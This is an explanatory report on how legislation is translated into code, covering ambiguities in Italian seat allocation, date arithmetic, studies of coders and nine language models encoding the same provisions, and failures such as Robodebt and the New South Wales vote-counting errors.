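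Reading C gives the same result in any order, provided there are no ties, and there were none in 2022. Once officials have fixed the list of excluded blocs, they can award each constituency's leftover seats using only that constituency's figures. In software, ties could make the result depend on the order again, because the law breaks some of them by drawing lots. If a program takes its draws from one stream of random numbers, the tie it reaches first gets the first number. Coppola recommends linking each draw to the identity of the party or constituency instead.

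Reading B left two seats empty, one in Sicily and one in Sardinia, so the Chamber would have met with 398 members. In Sardinia the centre-right took the first leftover seat. The other three blocs had reached their totals, and the centre-right had used up its only decimal part there, so no rule in the text gave the second seat to anyone. Transfers could not help, because no bloc had too many seats.

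Crafa had concluded that B always assigns the expected number of seats. The 1993 law had produced the same failure in 1994, 1996 and 2001, when officials filled the unassigned seats using a practice that was not in the text. Writing the article as an algorithm revealed that the order was unspecified, but only real votes showed that B could run out of eligible blocs.

Readings A and C gave each party the same total when the constituencies were in their official order or in reverse, because the transfers restored the totals. The readings differed only in which people won and where. The transfers often failed to do this when the order was random. Across 1,000 random orders, reading A left one or two seats empty in 29%, and in another 9% it filled the Chamber but gave a seat to a different party. Reading B left one to three seats empty in 46%.

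A lawyer could object that the law is more than its wording. The transfers in step 6 make sense only if blocs can end up with too many seats, which never happens under B. A reading that lets an arbitrary order choose the deputies is hard to reconcile with equal votes. Coppola accepts that C may be the only lawful reading for reasons like these, and claims only that the text alone is not enough to select it. The study therefore gives no reason to think that officials seated anyone unlawfully in 2022, but it does show that a citizen with the statute and the votes could not work out who had won without also knowing official practice.

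### Missing cases and circles

The empty seats under B are a missing case, like the medical leave that Canada's vacation-pay rules did not cover. Crafa found two more in the rules for transferring seats. When certain decimal parts are equal, the law gives no instruction, and the officials doing the count would have to choose. Both situations are rare and neither arose in 2022, so checking that election's results would not have revealed them.

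Article 84 does not settle whether a spare seat may go to a candidate who has already won elsewhere. A seat is spare when a party wins more seats in a college than it has candidates there, and it can then pass to another part of the country. The question arose in 2022, when officials assigned a spare seat from Campania to Alessandra Todde in Lombardy, although she had also won in Sardinia. They then had to decide which seat she would keep.

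Under Article 85, a candidate who wins in several colleges takes the seat in the one where the party had its lowest percentage. The other seats pass to the next names on the party's lists, but those people may have won elsewhere too. The winner in one college can therefore depend on the winner in another, and applying the article once may not be enough. Coppola's program repeats the check until nobody changes seat, which took a few rounds on the 2022 data.

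### Adding a month to 31 January

A legislature can specify how to round, as in Article 83, which requires officials to drop the fraction from the constituency quotient. Many statutes about time have no such rule. If a benefit starts on 31 January and lasts one month, adding one to the month gives an end date of 31 February. A program can round down to the last day of February, round up to 1 March, or stop with an error.

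Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024), in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, found that common software differs in how it rounds a date that doesn't exist, such as 29 February 2006. Adding two years to 29 February 2004 gives 28 February 2006 in Java's standard date library and 1 March 2006 in Coreutils, a widely used set of command-line tools. Python's standard date module avoids the problem because it has no operation for adding months.

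The difference can change how much tax someone owes under section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, the tax break on home sales that Catala's designers encoded. A surviving spouse can keep the $500,000 cap on tax-free profit for a sale "not later than 2 years after" the death. Suppose the death was on 29 February and the home was sold on 1 March two years later, at a profit of $400,000. If the program rounds the deadline up to 1 March, the sale is in time and the whole profit is tax-free. If it rounds down to 28 February, the cap falls to $250,000 and the seller owes tax on $150,000. A programmer who calls a date library may never notice the problem, whereas a tax lawyer with this client would notice it and look for precedent.

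No single convention would suit every law. Article 641 of the French civil procedure code rounds deadlines down. Some acts of the Council of the European Communities treat a month as 30 days, whereas the Indian Supreme Court held that a month varies in length for customs purposes. Monat and colleagues therefore built a date library for Catala in which the coder chooses the rounding. For a period of $y$ years, $m$ months and $d$ days, it calculates

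$$\text{date} +_r (y, m, d) = \operatorname{round}_r\big((\text{date} + y \text{ years}) + m \text{ months}\big) + d \text{ days},$$

where $r$ means up, down or stop. The library adds the years and months first, rounds once, and then adds the days.

The result can also depend on when the program rounds. Adding one year and one month to 29 February 2020 gives 29 March 2021, which is a valid date. But if the program adds the year first and rounds the nonexistent 29 February 2021 up to 1 March, adding the month gives 1 April. As in the Italian problem, though on a smaller scale, the same operations give different results in a different order.

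Monat and colleagues also built a tool that looks for such ambiguities without running the program on individual cases. It checks whether rounding up and rounding down could ever lead to different answers. Often they could not. For example, if a rule depends only on whether a deadline falls in 2027, 28 February and 1 March of that year give the same answer. Where the answers could differ, the tool gives the coder hints about dates that would reveal the difference. It found several date ambiguities in the Catala code for French housing benefits.

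A program can therefore run without exposing a gap in the law. Java's library returns a date without any warning, and a program that follows reading A on a single order produces a complete parliament. To expose the gap, someone has to compare two versions, test unusual cases or make the software stop where the law does not specify a result. Comparing versions by independent coders can reveal a gap when the coders have filled it differently.

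### Which gaps to close

No one has put forward a purpose for letting the order of the constituencies decide who enters parliament, or for letting a tax break depend on a date library, and it's hard to imagine a legislator defending either. A short amendment can close such gaps. Crafa drafted one for Article 83 that describes reading C in ordinary legal prose. Coppola's results support the choice of C, which reproduced the official outcome and did not depend on the order of the constituencies.

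The best time to make such a repair is before an election, when nobody knows who will gain from it. After the count, anyone can work out which eight deputies depend on the choice between A and C. Running a draft on old votes would give lawmakers an early warning. Crafa has since tried something close to this with a public administration, analysing a large region's electoral law and writing software for its November 2025 vote (Crafa, 2026, *The algorithm as the interface between the law and the code*).

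Servizio Studi della Camera dei deputati's *Disposizioni in materia di elezioni della Camera dei Deputati e del Senato* (2026), which compares the old law with the committee's July version of the national reform bill, shows that proportional seats would still be allocated under Articles 83 and 83-bis. The precise wording of those articles therefore remained important.

With "good character", by contrast, Parliament left officials to judge the whole person, though it could have listed disqualifying offences. Replacing that judgement, or the minister's choice in section 3(4), with a fixed test would change the policy, even if it simplified the code.

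The difficult cases arise when lawmakers choose an unclear phrase because they can't agree on a clear one. Crafa cites Renato Borruso, a former judge of Italy's highest appeal court, who thought compromise often produces evasive wording and gives judges too much power. Others may prefer an imperfect law to none. Either way, a coder who picks one reading settles a dispute the legislature left open.

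An ambiguity left in a law as a deliberate compromise can look just like a drafting mistake. Records of the debate may help distinguish them, as may a clause that names someone to decide. The ambiguity is more likely to be deliberate if each reading had supporters when the law passed. A coder who still cannot tell could keep the competing readings in the program. Coppola's software does this by making A, B and C options in a setting, so an official can compare their results before anyone chooses.

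## Do different coders and AI models encode the same provision in the same way?

Different coders and AI models usually encode the same provision differently. Researchers have given the same legal text to student programmers, law students and large language models, and the resulting programs have often produced different answers. The differences are hard to measure because two programs can look unlike each other and still give the same result in every case, or look almost identical and disagree in thousands of cases. Some differences are mistakes, while others are readings that a lawyer could defend.

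### Speeding tickets from one commute

A speed limit is about as definite as a law can be. In 2013, Lisa Shay, Gregory Conti and John Nelson of the US Military Academy at West Point, with the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, tested whether programmers would enforce one consistently. They gave 52 programmers the same record of an hour-long commute and asked each to work alone on a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*. The programmers were third-year computer science students and had two weeks. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the speeds came from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius, and the researchers compiled realistic speed limits by hand.

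The students worked under three sets of instructions. One group had to implement "the letter of the law". Another received a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked, along with a spoken briefing on it. The third probably had to follow the law's intent, since Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), a report on the researchers' presentation, contrasts programs that punish every violation with programs that tolerate minor ones.

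For this single trip, the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. To see how this can happen, suppose a car's computer records its speed once a second in a 55 mph zone. The car travels at 58 mph for 40 seconds, then at 55 for two seconds, then at 57 for 20 seconds.

| Rule in the program | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One ticket for each reading above the limit | 60 |
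| One ticket for each unbroken run of readings above the limit | 2 |
| One ticket for each run, ignoring dips of less than five seconds | 1 |
| One ticket for each run more than 5 mph above the limit | 0 |

If the computer recorded the speed twice a second, the top row would rise to 120 tickets and the others would stay the same. Legislatures had little reason to define precisely what counts as a single speeding offence when officers took only occasional readings with speed guns. Officers also usually allow drivers a margin of 5 to 10 mph. One argument for some margin is that hills on the commute pushed the car over the limit even with the cruise control set exactly at it.

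The full range overstates how much people disagree about the same task, since the three groups had different instructions. The students also had no legal training, and nobody was going to receive the tickets. When the researchers asked the students afterwards whether they would want to drive on roads where their own programs enforced the limit, all of them said no, except one who would agree if she could write in a secret exemption for herself. Many of the students evidently wrote programs that they thought followed the instructions but did not think were fair.

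The researchers concluded that code applies a rule evenly but also locks in the programmer's assumptions. They thought an official specification and rigorous testing would reduce the variation, and they recommended a standards body and open code. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015), Hartzog, Conti and colleagues later argued for keeping some human inefficiency in automated systems.

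### Three coders and the Copyright Act

*Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) studied three legally trained research assistants who encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act 1968 over two weeks in late 2020. The three already knew each other's work from a larger encoding project. Coders with legal training could reasonably be expected to agree more than those without it, especially if they settled their vocabulary first.

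They wrote in Turnip, a language based on defeasible deontic logic, which combines defeasible rules with symbols for what the law requires, permits, prohibits or exempts. A coder first defines terms that are either true or false, such as "is a person", then connects them with if-then rules. As in Catala, the coder can give one rule priority over another.

In the first week the coders encoded four exceptions to copyright infringement without contacting each other. These exceptions allow fair use of a work for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. Before the second week's coding, they met for two hours and drew up a common list of terms. They then encoded the sections on what copyright covers and what infringes it. They had up to seven and a half hours for coding each week.

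Witt and colleagues then used a program to compare the text of the three files, two at a time. Their measure of similarity was

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{number of terms in both files}}{\text{average number of terms per file}},$$

and they compared rules in the same way. They also repeated the comparison after cleaning the files by hand, which meant standardising capital letters and tenses, removing words such as "the", and repairing rules that would not run.

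| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The study's design almost guaranteed the large rise in shared terms, because people who have just agreed on a list of terms tend to use it. The provisions also changed between the weeks, so differences in their wording may explain some of the rise. With only three coders, the percentages are weak evidence of what other teams would achieve.

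More importantly, this measure compares the wording of the code, not the answers it gives. In Turnip, a coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two equivalent rules, and the program counts the two versions as different. The coders may therefore have agreed about some exceptions despite the 0% for rules in the first week, and the 38.72% doesn't measure how often the cleaned files would reach the same conclusion about a photocopied chapter.

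### What cleaning could not settle

Some of the remaining differences came from how finely the coders divided the text. For the research exception, one coder used a single term for "research or study", while another used eight, separating research from study and lecturing from teaching. An Australian court had considered research and study separately in *De Garis v Neville Jeffress Pidler*, so Witt and colleagues thought the single term risked departing from the law. The single term would still give the right answer if the program's user knew what both words covered, since either purpose is enough for the exception.

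The coders differed more seriously on section 40(2), which lists five matters to which regard "shall be had" in deciding whether a use is fair. "Shall" makes considering them compulsory, but only two of the three coders marked them as obligations. In the rules printed in the article, only one coder includes how substantial the copied part is, though the other two may have covered this elsewhere in their files.

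The difference between another pair of encodings looks harmless. Section 31(1)(c) gives the owner of certain works an exclusive right over commercial rental, unless the work is a computer program. Two coders handled this exception differently, as this simplified version shows.

```
Coder 1
    work and not computer_program => rental_right

Coder 2
    work => rental_right
    computer_program => not rental_right
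    (the rule about computer programs is stronger)
```

Witt and colleagues describe both approaches as technically sound, and both give the same answer once the user has stated whether the work is a computer program. They differ when the user leaves the question blank, because in this logic a rule applies only when someone has established all its conditions. Coder 1's version does not grant the right, because nobody has established that the work is not a computer program. Coder 2's version grants it, because nothing has defeated the general rule. The foundling provision in the British Nationality Act caused a similar difficulty in 1986. In both cases, the coder has decided what to assume when a fact is missing, and in a dispute that assumption can determine who has to prove the fact.

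The coders marked vague terms such as "sufficient acknowledgment" with an asterisk in the description to show that a person had to decide. They could not have asked a court to decide beforehand, because Australia's federal courts rule only on actual disputes. Witt and colleagues therefore recommend "legal alignment", in which the coder reads each provision in the context of the whole Act, considers its purpose, consults decided cases, and then tests the code against those cases. The team carried out only preliminary tests on selected cases, so the experiment does not show how often the encodings matched the law. It did show that cleaning can accidentally change a rule's meaning when the coder changes the rule's structure to suit the programming language.

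### Adding a lawyer to the team

A common recommendation is to have programmers and lawyers work together. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Code-ifying the Law* with 15 teams at an American university. Five teams had one computer scientist, four had two, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team had up to five hours to build a web page that asked people about their debts and predicted whether an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code applied to them.

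The excerpt lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts for fraud or embezzlement, child support and alimony. An obligation to repay an educational benefit also remains, unless repayment would impose "undue hardship" on the debtor and the debtor's dependents. Escher and colleagues chose the excerpt because courts agree that each debt must be assessed separately but disagree on what "undue hardship" means. Under separate assessment, a person may still have to pay child support but no longer owe a hospital. For undue hardship, most federal appeals courts require debtors to prove that they could not maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Courts in two of the country's judicial regions use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances.

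The researchers checked the settled feature by running each tool on invented debtors with several kinds of debt. Most of the tools gave incorrect advice, including those from teams with a law student. They also tended to make the hardship test stricter than it is. The participants did not notice these errors, and the computer scientists in particular were overconfident in their tools.

Recordings of the sessions help explain why. The computer scientists considered the task simple and spent a median of about seven minutes researching the law online, compared with about 31 minutes for the law students. Several teams concluded that a fraudster could escape every debt by taking out a student loan. One pair remarked that this didn't seem right but apparently followed from the text. Another participant looked up "dependents" and found material on tax law, without realising that bankruptcy law defines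 the word differently. Some computer scientists found the courts' hardship tests but left them out because they thought a faithful program should stick to the words of the statute.

Six mixed teams are too few to measure how much a lawyer helps, and the law students were not bankruptcy specialists. Escher and colleagues compare the conditions to those of legal hackathons and small nonprofit projects, and caution against applying the results to companies that have refined tax software for decades. The study does show that adding a lawyer isn't enough if the lawyer can't follow the code and the programmer doesn't know which legal questions to ask. The errors in handling several debts are especially strong evidence of this, since no court disagreed about that part of the law.

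### How a solver finds the cases that differ

Escher and colleagues could write test cases because they knew the correct answers. When nobody knows the answer, or nobody has thought of the awkward case, a coder needs another way to find where two encodings give different results. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) describes a method that compares the decisions two encodings produce.

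They illustrate it with an invented rule on data retention. An organisation may keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. The rule then lists two grounds, that the retention period has expired and that the person has requested erasure, with neither "and" nor "or" between them. Let $b$ mean that there is a legal basis, $p$ that the period has expired, and $e$ that the person has requested erasure. Encoding A treats either ground as enough for deletion, while encoding B requires both. The conditions for keeping the data are then

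$$f_A = b \land \neg(p \lor e), \qquad f_B = b \land \neg(p \land e).$$

The two encodings disagree when exactly one of these formulas is true, which logicians write with the symbol $\oplus$:

$$f_A \oplus f_B = b \land (p \oplus e).$$

In words, they disagree whenever there is a legal basis and exactly one of the two grounds applies.

| Legal basis? | Period expired? | Erasure requested? | May keep under A | May keep under B |
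|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | No | No |

A person can check every combination of three conditions in a table, but 30 conditions have more than a billion combinations. Vernie and Grabmair use a SAT solver, which is software that searches for values that make a logical formula true, usually without trying every combination.

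1. The solver looks for any combination of facts on which the two encodings disagree.
2. It removes facts that make no difference. If the combination specified that the organisation was a hospital, but the encodings would disagree about any organisation, that fact would go.
3. It records the shortened case and excludes everything the case covers from the rest of the search.
4. It repeats the search until no disagreement remains.

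If the solver finds nothing in step 1, it has proved that the two encodings always agree on the conditions it compared. Otherwise it produces a list of short cases that together cover every disagreement. For the retention rule, the list has two cases, one for each ground that can apply without the other.

A language model then turns selected cases into stories. In one, a hospital has a legal basis for holding a patient's records, the retention period expired last month, and the patient has not asked for erasure. The hospital may keep the records under encoding B but not under encoding A. A lawyer can consider the case without reading any code, which is an advantage given the communication problems that Escher and colleagues observed.

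The solver can compare two encodings only if they refer to the same conditions, and coders rarely choose the same ones. Encoding A, for instance, has a single condition for the erasure request, while encoding B divides it into the channels through which a person can make the request. Vernie and Grabmair had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, match the conditions that represent the same legal concept. The solver then compares the encodings at the most detailed level they share. Here that level is the erasure request as a whole, so the comparison does not detect mistakes about the channels.

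To show how much of each encoding takes part, they calculate what they call coverage. All five elements of encoding A enter the comparison, but only five of B's seven do. The coverage of the pair is the geometric mean of these shares,

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{5}{5} \times \tfrac{5}{7}} \approx 0.85.$$

### What nine language models produced

Vernie and Grabmair asked nine models, each from a different company, to encode ten provisions of EU law. These included parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the AI Act and the directive on unfair contract terms. Each encoding was a tree of yes-or-no conditions leading to a single conclusion, for example that a company's use of personal data is lawful.

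Each of the ten provisions had nine encodings, which made 36 pairs per provision and 360 in total. Vernie and Grabmair excluded pairs with coverage below 0.4 because 89% of those counted as equivalent, mostly because there was nothing to compare. Roughly half of the remaining 304 pairs were logically equivalent, and the others disagreed on at least one case.

Encodings that shared more concepts did not have fewer disagreements. The rank correlation between coverage and the number of disagreement cases was 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two always rise together. Coverage measures whether two encodings contain the same concepts, not how they connect them, so encodings with high coverage can still disagree. The retention example has high coverage, but replacing one "or" with "and" changes who may keep data.

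The solver found as many as 58,283 disagreement cases for a single pair. One misplaced "and" can produce thousands of these cases by combining with other conditions, so the count overstates the number of separate legal disputes. Vernie and Grabmair grouped the cases by where in the encodings the disagreement began and kept at most 25 per provision. This left 148 cases across all ten provisions, few enough for a lawyer to read.

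Gemini 3.1 Pro's encodings differed from the other model's in 71% of the pairs that included it, compared with 32% for Qwen 3.5. These figures don't measure the models' quality, because a model that disagrees with all the others could be the only one that is right. For several models, the rate ranged from 0% on one provision to 100% on another, so it depended heavily on the provision.

The even split describes only these 304 pairs, not AI encoding in general. Vernie and Grabmair chose provisions with nested conditions, and the models received only the article, without the definitions, guidelines and court decisions that a lawyer would consult. Each model encoded each provision only once, so some of the variation may be what would appear if the same model repeated the task. Nobody had a correct set of matches to check Claude's against, and a bad match could create or hide a disagreement.

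### Errors and defensible differences

One of the 148 cases concerns Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans systems that use biometric data, such as facial measurements, to infer people's race and certain other characteristics. The ban does not cover "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". It is unclear whether the law enforcement exemption covers all biometric data or only data that was lawfully acquired.

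In the test case, a company sells police forces a system that infers race from the shape of people's faces, and the system does not label or filter lawfully acquired datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 encoded law enforcement as a separate exemption, which makes the system legal. Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 also required lawful acquisition, so the system is prohibited under their encodings. The ninth model, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced a tree without this fork.

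Allen found the same kind of grouping ambiguity in the Uniform Sales Act, but much more is at stake here. Vernie and Grabmair report that human readers also disagree about it. The European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one illustration of a single exemption, whereas civil-society groups argue that the wording supports a narrower reading. Vernie and Grabmair take no side. Even if the models had not tied, choosing the majority's reading would not have settled the question, which has to be resolved by a court or an amendment.

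Kimi's encoding of Article 3 of the unfair terms directive contained a plain error. Under that article, a contract term can be unfair only if the parties did not negotiate it individually. A term that the business drafted in advance, so that the consumer could not influence it, always counts as not individually negotiated. A business that claims it negotiated a standard term has to prove it. Kimi's encoding treated a term as not negotiated only if the business had drafted it in advance and also failed to prove negotiation. The encodings by Claude and GLM required only one of the two.

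The difference matters to Maria, a hypothetical gym member whose contract limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500. The manager made up the clause on the spot, gave Maria no chance to change it, and cannot prove that they negotiated it. Under Kimi's encoding, the clause is fair because the gym did not draft it in advance. Vernie and Grabmair reject this because the rule about proof exists to protect consumers and does not add another requirement for them to meet.

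The solver's output does not distinguish these two kinds of disagreement, because both appear as a case with two different answers. A lawyer has to check whether the rest of the text, the purpose of the provision or a binding decision rules out one of the readings. Kimi's reading fails this check, as does a bankruptcy tool that lets one debt determine the outcome for all the others. Both readings of the biometric exemption still have serious defenders. For "undue hardship", the answer depends on the place, since by Escher and colleagues' account of the courts, a tool that applies the stricter test is right in New York but wrong in Boston.

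### Why agreement does not prove correctness

Maria's case reveals another error, which the comparison did not find because both encodings contain it. GLM's and Kimi's encodings count a term as not negotiated only if it was drafted in advance. The directive says that such terms always count as not negotiated, but it leaves room for others. Maria's clause seems to be one of these, since the manager improvised it and she could not influence it. GLM's encoding gives the right result only because the gym cannot prove that the clause was negotiated. However, the directive's rule about proof refers to a "standard term", and an improvised clause arguably isn't one.

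Coders who work separately can easily make the same mistake. Several teams in Escher and colleagues' study independently believed that a student loan would release a fraudster from other debts, and comparing only those teams' tools might have made that reading look sound. The nine language models all worked from the same excerpts, without the surrounding law. If an excerpt used a word that another article defines in an unusual way, all nine could adopt the ordinary meaning and agree on the wrong reading. Settling the vocabulary first, as the Australian coders did in their second week, makes files easier to combine but can pass one person's misreading on to everybody.

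Comparing models' encodings with a human expert's can catch an error that all the models share, provided the expert avoided it. Vernie and Grabmair describe a 2026 study in which David Graus scored models' encodings by the share of input combinations for which they gave the same result as a human's encoding. Like Vernie and Grabmair, Graus found encodings that were very similar in structure but often gave different results.

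Such a score can mislead because it gives a common situation and a nearly impossible one the same weight. In the data retention example, encodings A and B agree on six of the eight possible combinations, or 75%, but four of those six are cases without any legal basis, where the answer is obvious. Among organisations that do have a legal basis, the encodings disagree in half the combinations, and these could include most of the cases that people bring.

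The human encoding is also only one interpretation. Witt and colleagues say this of all encodings of Australian statutes, because only the courts can finally determine what a statute means. Where a past judgment exists, it is therefore a better test than a second program. A coder can enter the facts of the case and check whether the program reaches the court's result. But a new provision has no judgments yet, and an old one has them only for disputes that somebody could afford to take to court.

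## What has happened when government software settled what a law meant?

Government software can decide thousands of cases before a court considers one. In Australia, automated systems have cancelled benefits unlawfully and produced debts that people did not owe. A vote-counting program there probably caused a candidate to lose a council seat. These errors went uncorrected for years.

Some of the programs contradicted a clear rule, the vote-counting program silently applied one reading of an unclear rule, and one benefits system left out a judgement that the law required. Programmers can fix a contradiction by making the code follow the rule, but someone with authority has to choose how to read an unclear rule, and someone has to make the missing judgement.

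| System | What the law required | What the software did | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Assess income for each fortnight | Spread a year's income evenly over the year | Contradicted a clear rule |
| Reconnection deadline, from 2020 | Allow four weeks from the notice to reconnect | Counted from an earlier notice | Contradicted a clear rule |
| New South Wales council vote count, 2012 | Use votes from the "last transfer", which the law did not define | Included votes from earlier transfers | Picked one reading of an unclear rule |
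| Benefit cancellations, 2022–2024 | Decide whether cancelling is appropriate | Cancelled automatically | Left out a required judgement |

### Averaging a year's income

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry that reported in July 2023, the Department of Human Services developed the proposal and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which divides a person's annual income equally among the fortnights of the year.

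An example with invented figures shows how this creates a debt. A benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200. Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses the job and draws the benefit for the other 13. The year's income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

| | Using actual income | Using averaged income |
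|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $600 | $600 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $200 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $7,800 | $2,600 |
| Benefit already paid | $7,800 | $7,800 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,200 |

This person reported every dollar correctly and owes nothing. Averaging would have been correct for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, explained on the site Austaxpolicy that the method in effect assumed stable earnings. Stable earnings were unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the academic year does not match the tax year.

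The commission found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law's rules for calculating income. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, gave the main legal objection that the government had to be satisfied that a person was overpaid in a particular fortnight before claiming money back, and an annual figure cannot establish that. Officials had used averaging before, but rarely and usually with the recipient's agreement. Under Robodebt, an average could be the only evidence of a debt, so recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money. For a debt from 2010–11, that could mean finding payslips several years old.

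The scheme used this method because the government chose it, not because a programmer misread a statute. Escher and colleagues cite research that found the developers could have followed standards from lawyers and officials but prioritized an efficient design that saved the government money.

The Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims above 500,000.

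Victims, public servants and legal experts objected to Robodebt for years. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued even though a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous appeals. These decisions helped only the people who had appealed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing significant tribunal decisions and setting up a system to bring important cases to the attention of senior officials.

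The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, reports that the government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Scott Morrison, then prime minister, apologised that June.

The commission also recommended that agencies publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. In Robodebt's case, one worked example like the one above would have shown an expert the fault, with hardly any need for the code.

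### A deadline that started too early

The Targeted Compliance Framework, another Australian system, had a smaller error involving dates. Introduced in 2018, it penalises people on benefits who do not complete required tasks, such as applying for jobs or attending appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and another agency, Services Australia, delivers the payments. Software runs most of the framework.

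If the government suspends someone's payment, it must tell them what to do to restore it. They have four weeks from that notice to comply or give a valid reason for not complying. If they do neither, they may lose the benefit altogether. According to the timeline in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the software counted the four weeks from when it notified people of the original failure, which gave them two days too few.

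Suppose a person received notice of the failure on 1 March and notice of how to reconnect on 3 March. Counting 28 days from the second notice, as the law required, gives a deadline of 31 March, but the software would have counted from the first and used 29 March. A person who reconnected on 30 March would have lost the benefit despite meeting the legal deadline. Unlike the late-fee sentence discussed earlier, this law specified which notice counted.

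DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* traces the problem to a change in December 2020. The department found the problem in September 2024 while working on the system, and stopped these cancellations. It then corrected the dates and notices, and resumed cancellations on 26 October 2026.

The number of people who lost money is still unclear. Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026) reports that the government has invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation, though the unlawful decisions were cancellations, not suspensions as the headline says. An earlier *Guardian* headline put the number of people with illegally cancelled payments above 300,000. Neither figure shows how many would have kept their benefit if they had been given two more days, and DEWR warns that an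 invitation does not guarantee payment.

Old software can be hard to correct even when the rule is clear. In 2020, the department identified an error that kept people in the framework's penalty stage for too long, and it later found a second error with the same effect. Together they affected 1,165 people. The department's 2023 fixes caused a third error, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people.

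Software can also add something that is not in the law. Escher and colleagues describe how the Colorado Benefits Management System asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appeared in neither the law nor the supplementary guidance. A reviewer who checked that every legal rule had matching code could have missed this question. Finding it requires tracing each question in the software back to a rule.

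### Which votes came last?

The New South Wales vote count, mentioned earlier, began with an unclear rule. Voters in the state's council elections rank the candidates, and a candidate needs a fixed number of votes, called the quota, to win a seat. With $v$ voters and $s$ seats, the quota is

$$Q = \left\lfloor \frac{v}{s+1} \right\rfloor + 1,$$

where the brackets mean that officials drop any fraction. For example, 10,000 voters and four seats give a quota of 2,001. If a winner has more votes than the quota, the surplus goes to other candidates according to the voters' next choices. If nobody has reached the quota, officials exclude the candidate with the fewest votes and pass on that candidate's votes.

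In the 2012 and 2016 council elections, New South Wales selected winning candidates' surplus votes by random sampling. Conway, Blom and colleagues (2016) found in *An analysis of New South Wales electronic vote counting* that the legislation seemed meant to limit the sample to votes the winner had received in the "last transfer", but did not define that term.

The electoral commission tried to settle this in its software specification. The specification's prose limited the sample to votes that had brought the candidate up to the quota, but the pseudocode immediately below could also include earlier transfers, and the software followed the pseudocode.

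The difference mattered in the 2012 election for Griffith council, where Paul Rossetto received votes from four transfers.

| Count | Source of the votes | Votes to Rossetto |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Napoli's surplus | 79 |
| 10 | Thorpe's surplus | 0 |
| 11 | Croce's surplus | 4 |
| 12 | Hopper's exclusion | 99 |

The 99 votes from Hopper took Rossetto past the quota. Under the prose rules, officials could use only those 99 to distribute Rossetto's surplus, but the software used all 182. Many of the 99 had no further choice marked on them, so using the larger pool passed more votes to the remaining candidates. Most went to Alison Balind, who overtook Rina Mercuri for a seat.

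Because the sampling was random, repeating a count could elect someone else. Conway and colleagues wrote their own program and ran it a million times for each contest. Under the written rules, Mercuri won 91% of the time, but under the official software's method she had about a 10% chance of winning. Coppola says the software changed the result, which is slightly too definite because Mercuri might have lost a correct count by chance. Conway and colleagues also cautioned that their own code could contain errors.

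No one appears to have chosen the 2012 reading deliberately. In a similar case in Gwydir in 2008, the commission's previous software used only the 110 votes from the last transfer and left out seven earlier ones. The legislation dated from 2005, so the reading changed when the commission replaced its software.

A vote-counting expert certified that the specification matched the law, and a testing company certified that the software matched the specification, but neither noticed that the specification contradicted itself. Conway and colleagues noticed only after spending days trying to reconcile their results with the official ones. The commission corrected the program before the 2016 elections, but Conway and colleagues then found two new errors.

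One of these errors plainly contradicted the specification. In Bland, four candidates had equal fractions of a vote, and the software could round up only three of them. Their whole numbers were 9, 7, 5 and 3, and the specification gave priority to the largest. The software rounded up the candidate with 3 instead of the one with 5. Conway and colleagues guessed that the new errors had not changed who won, but could not confirm this without the source code.

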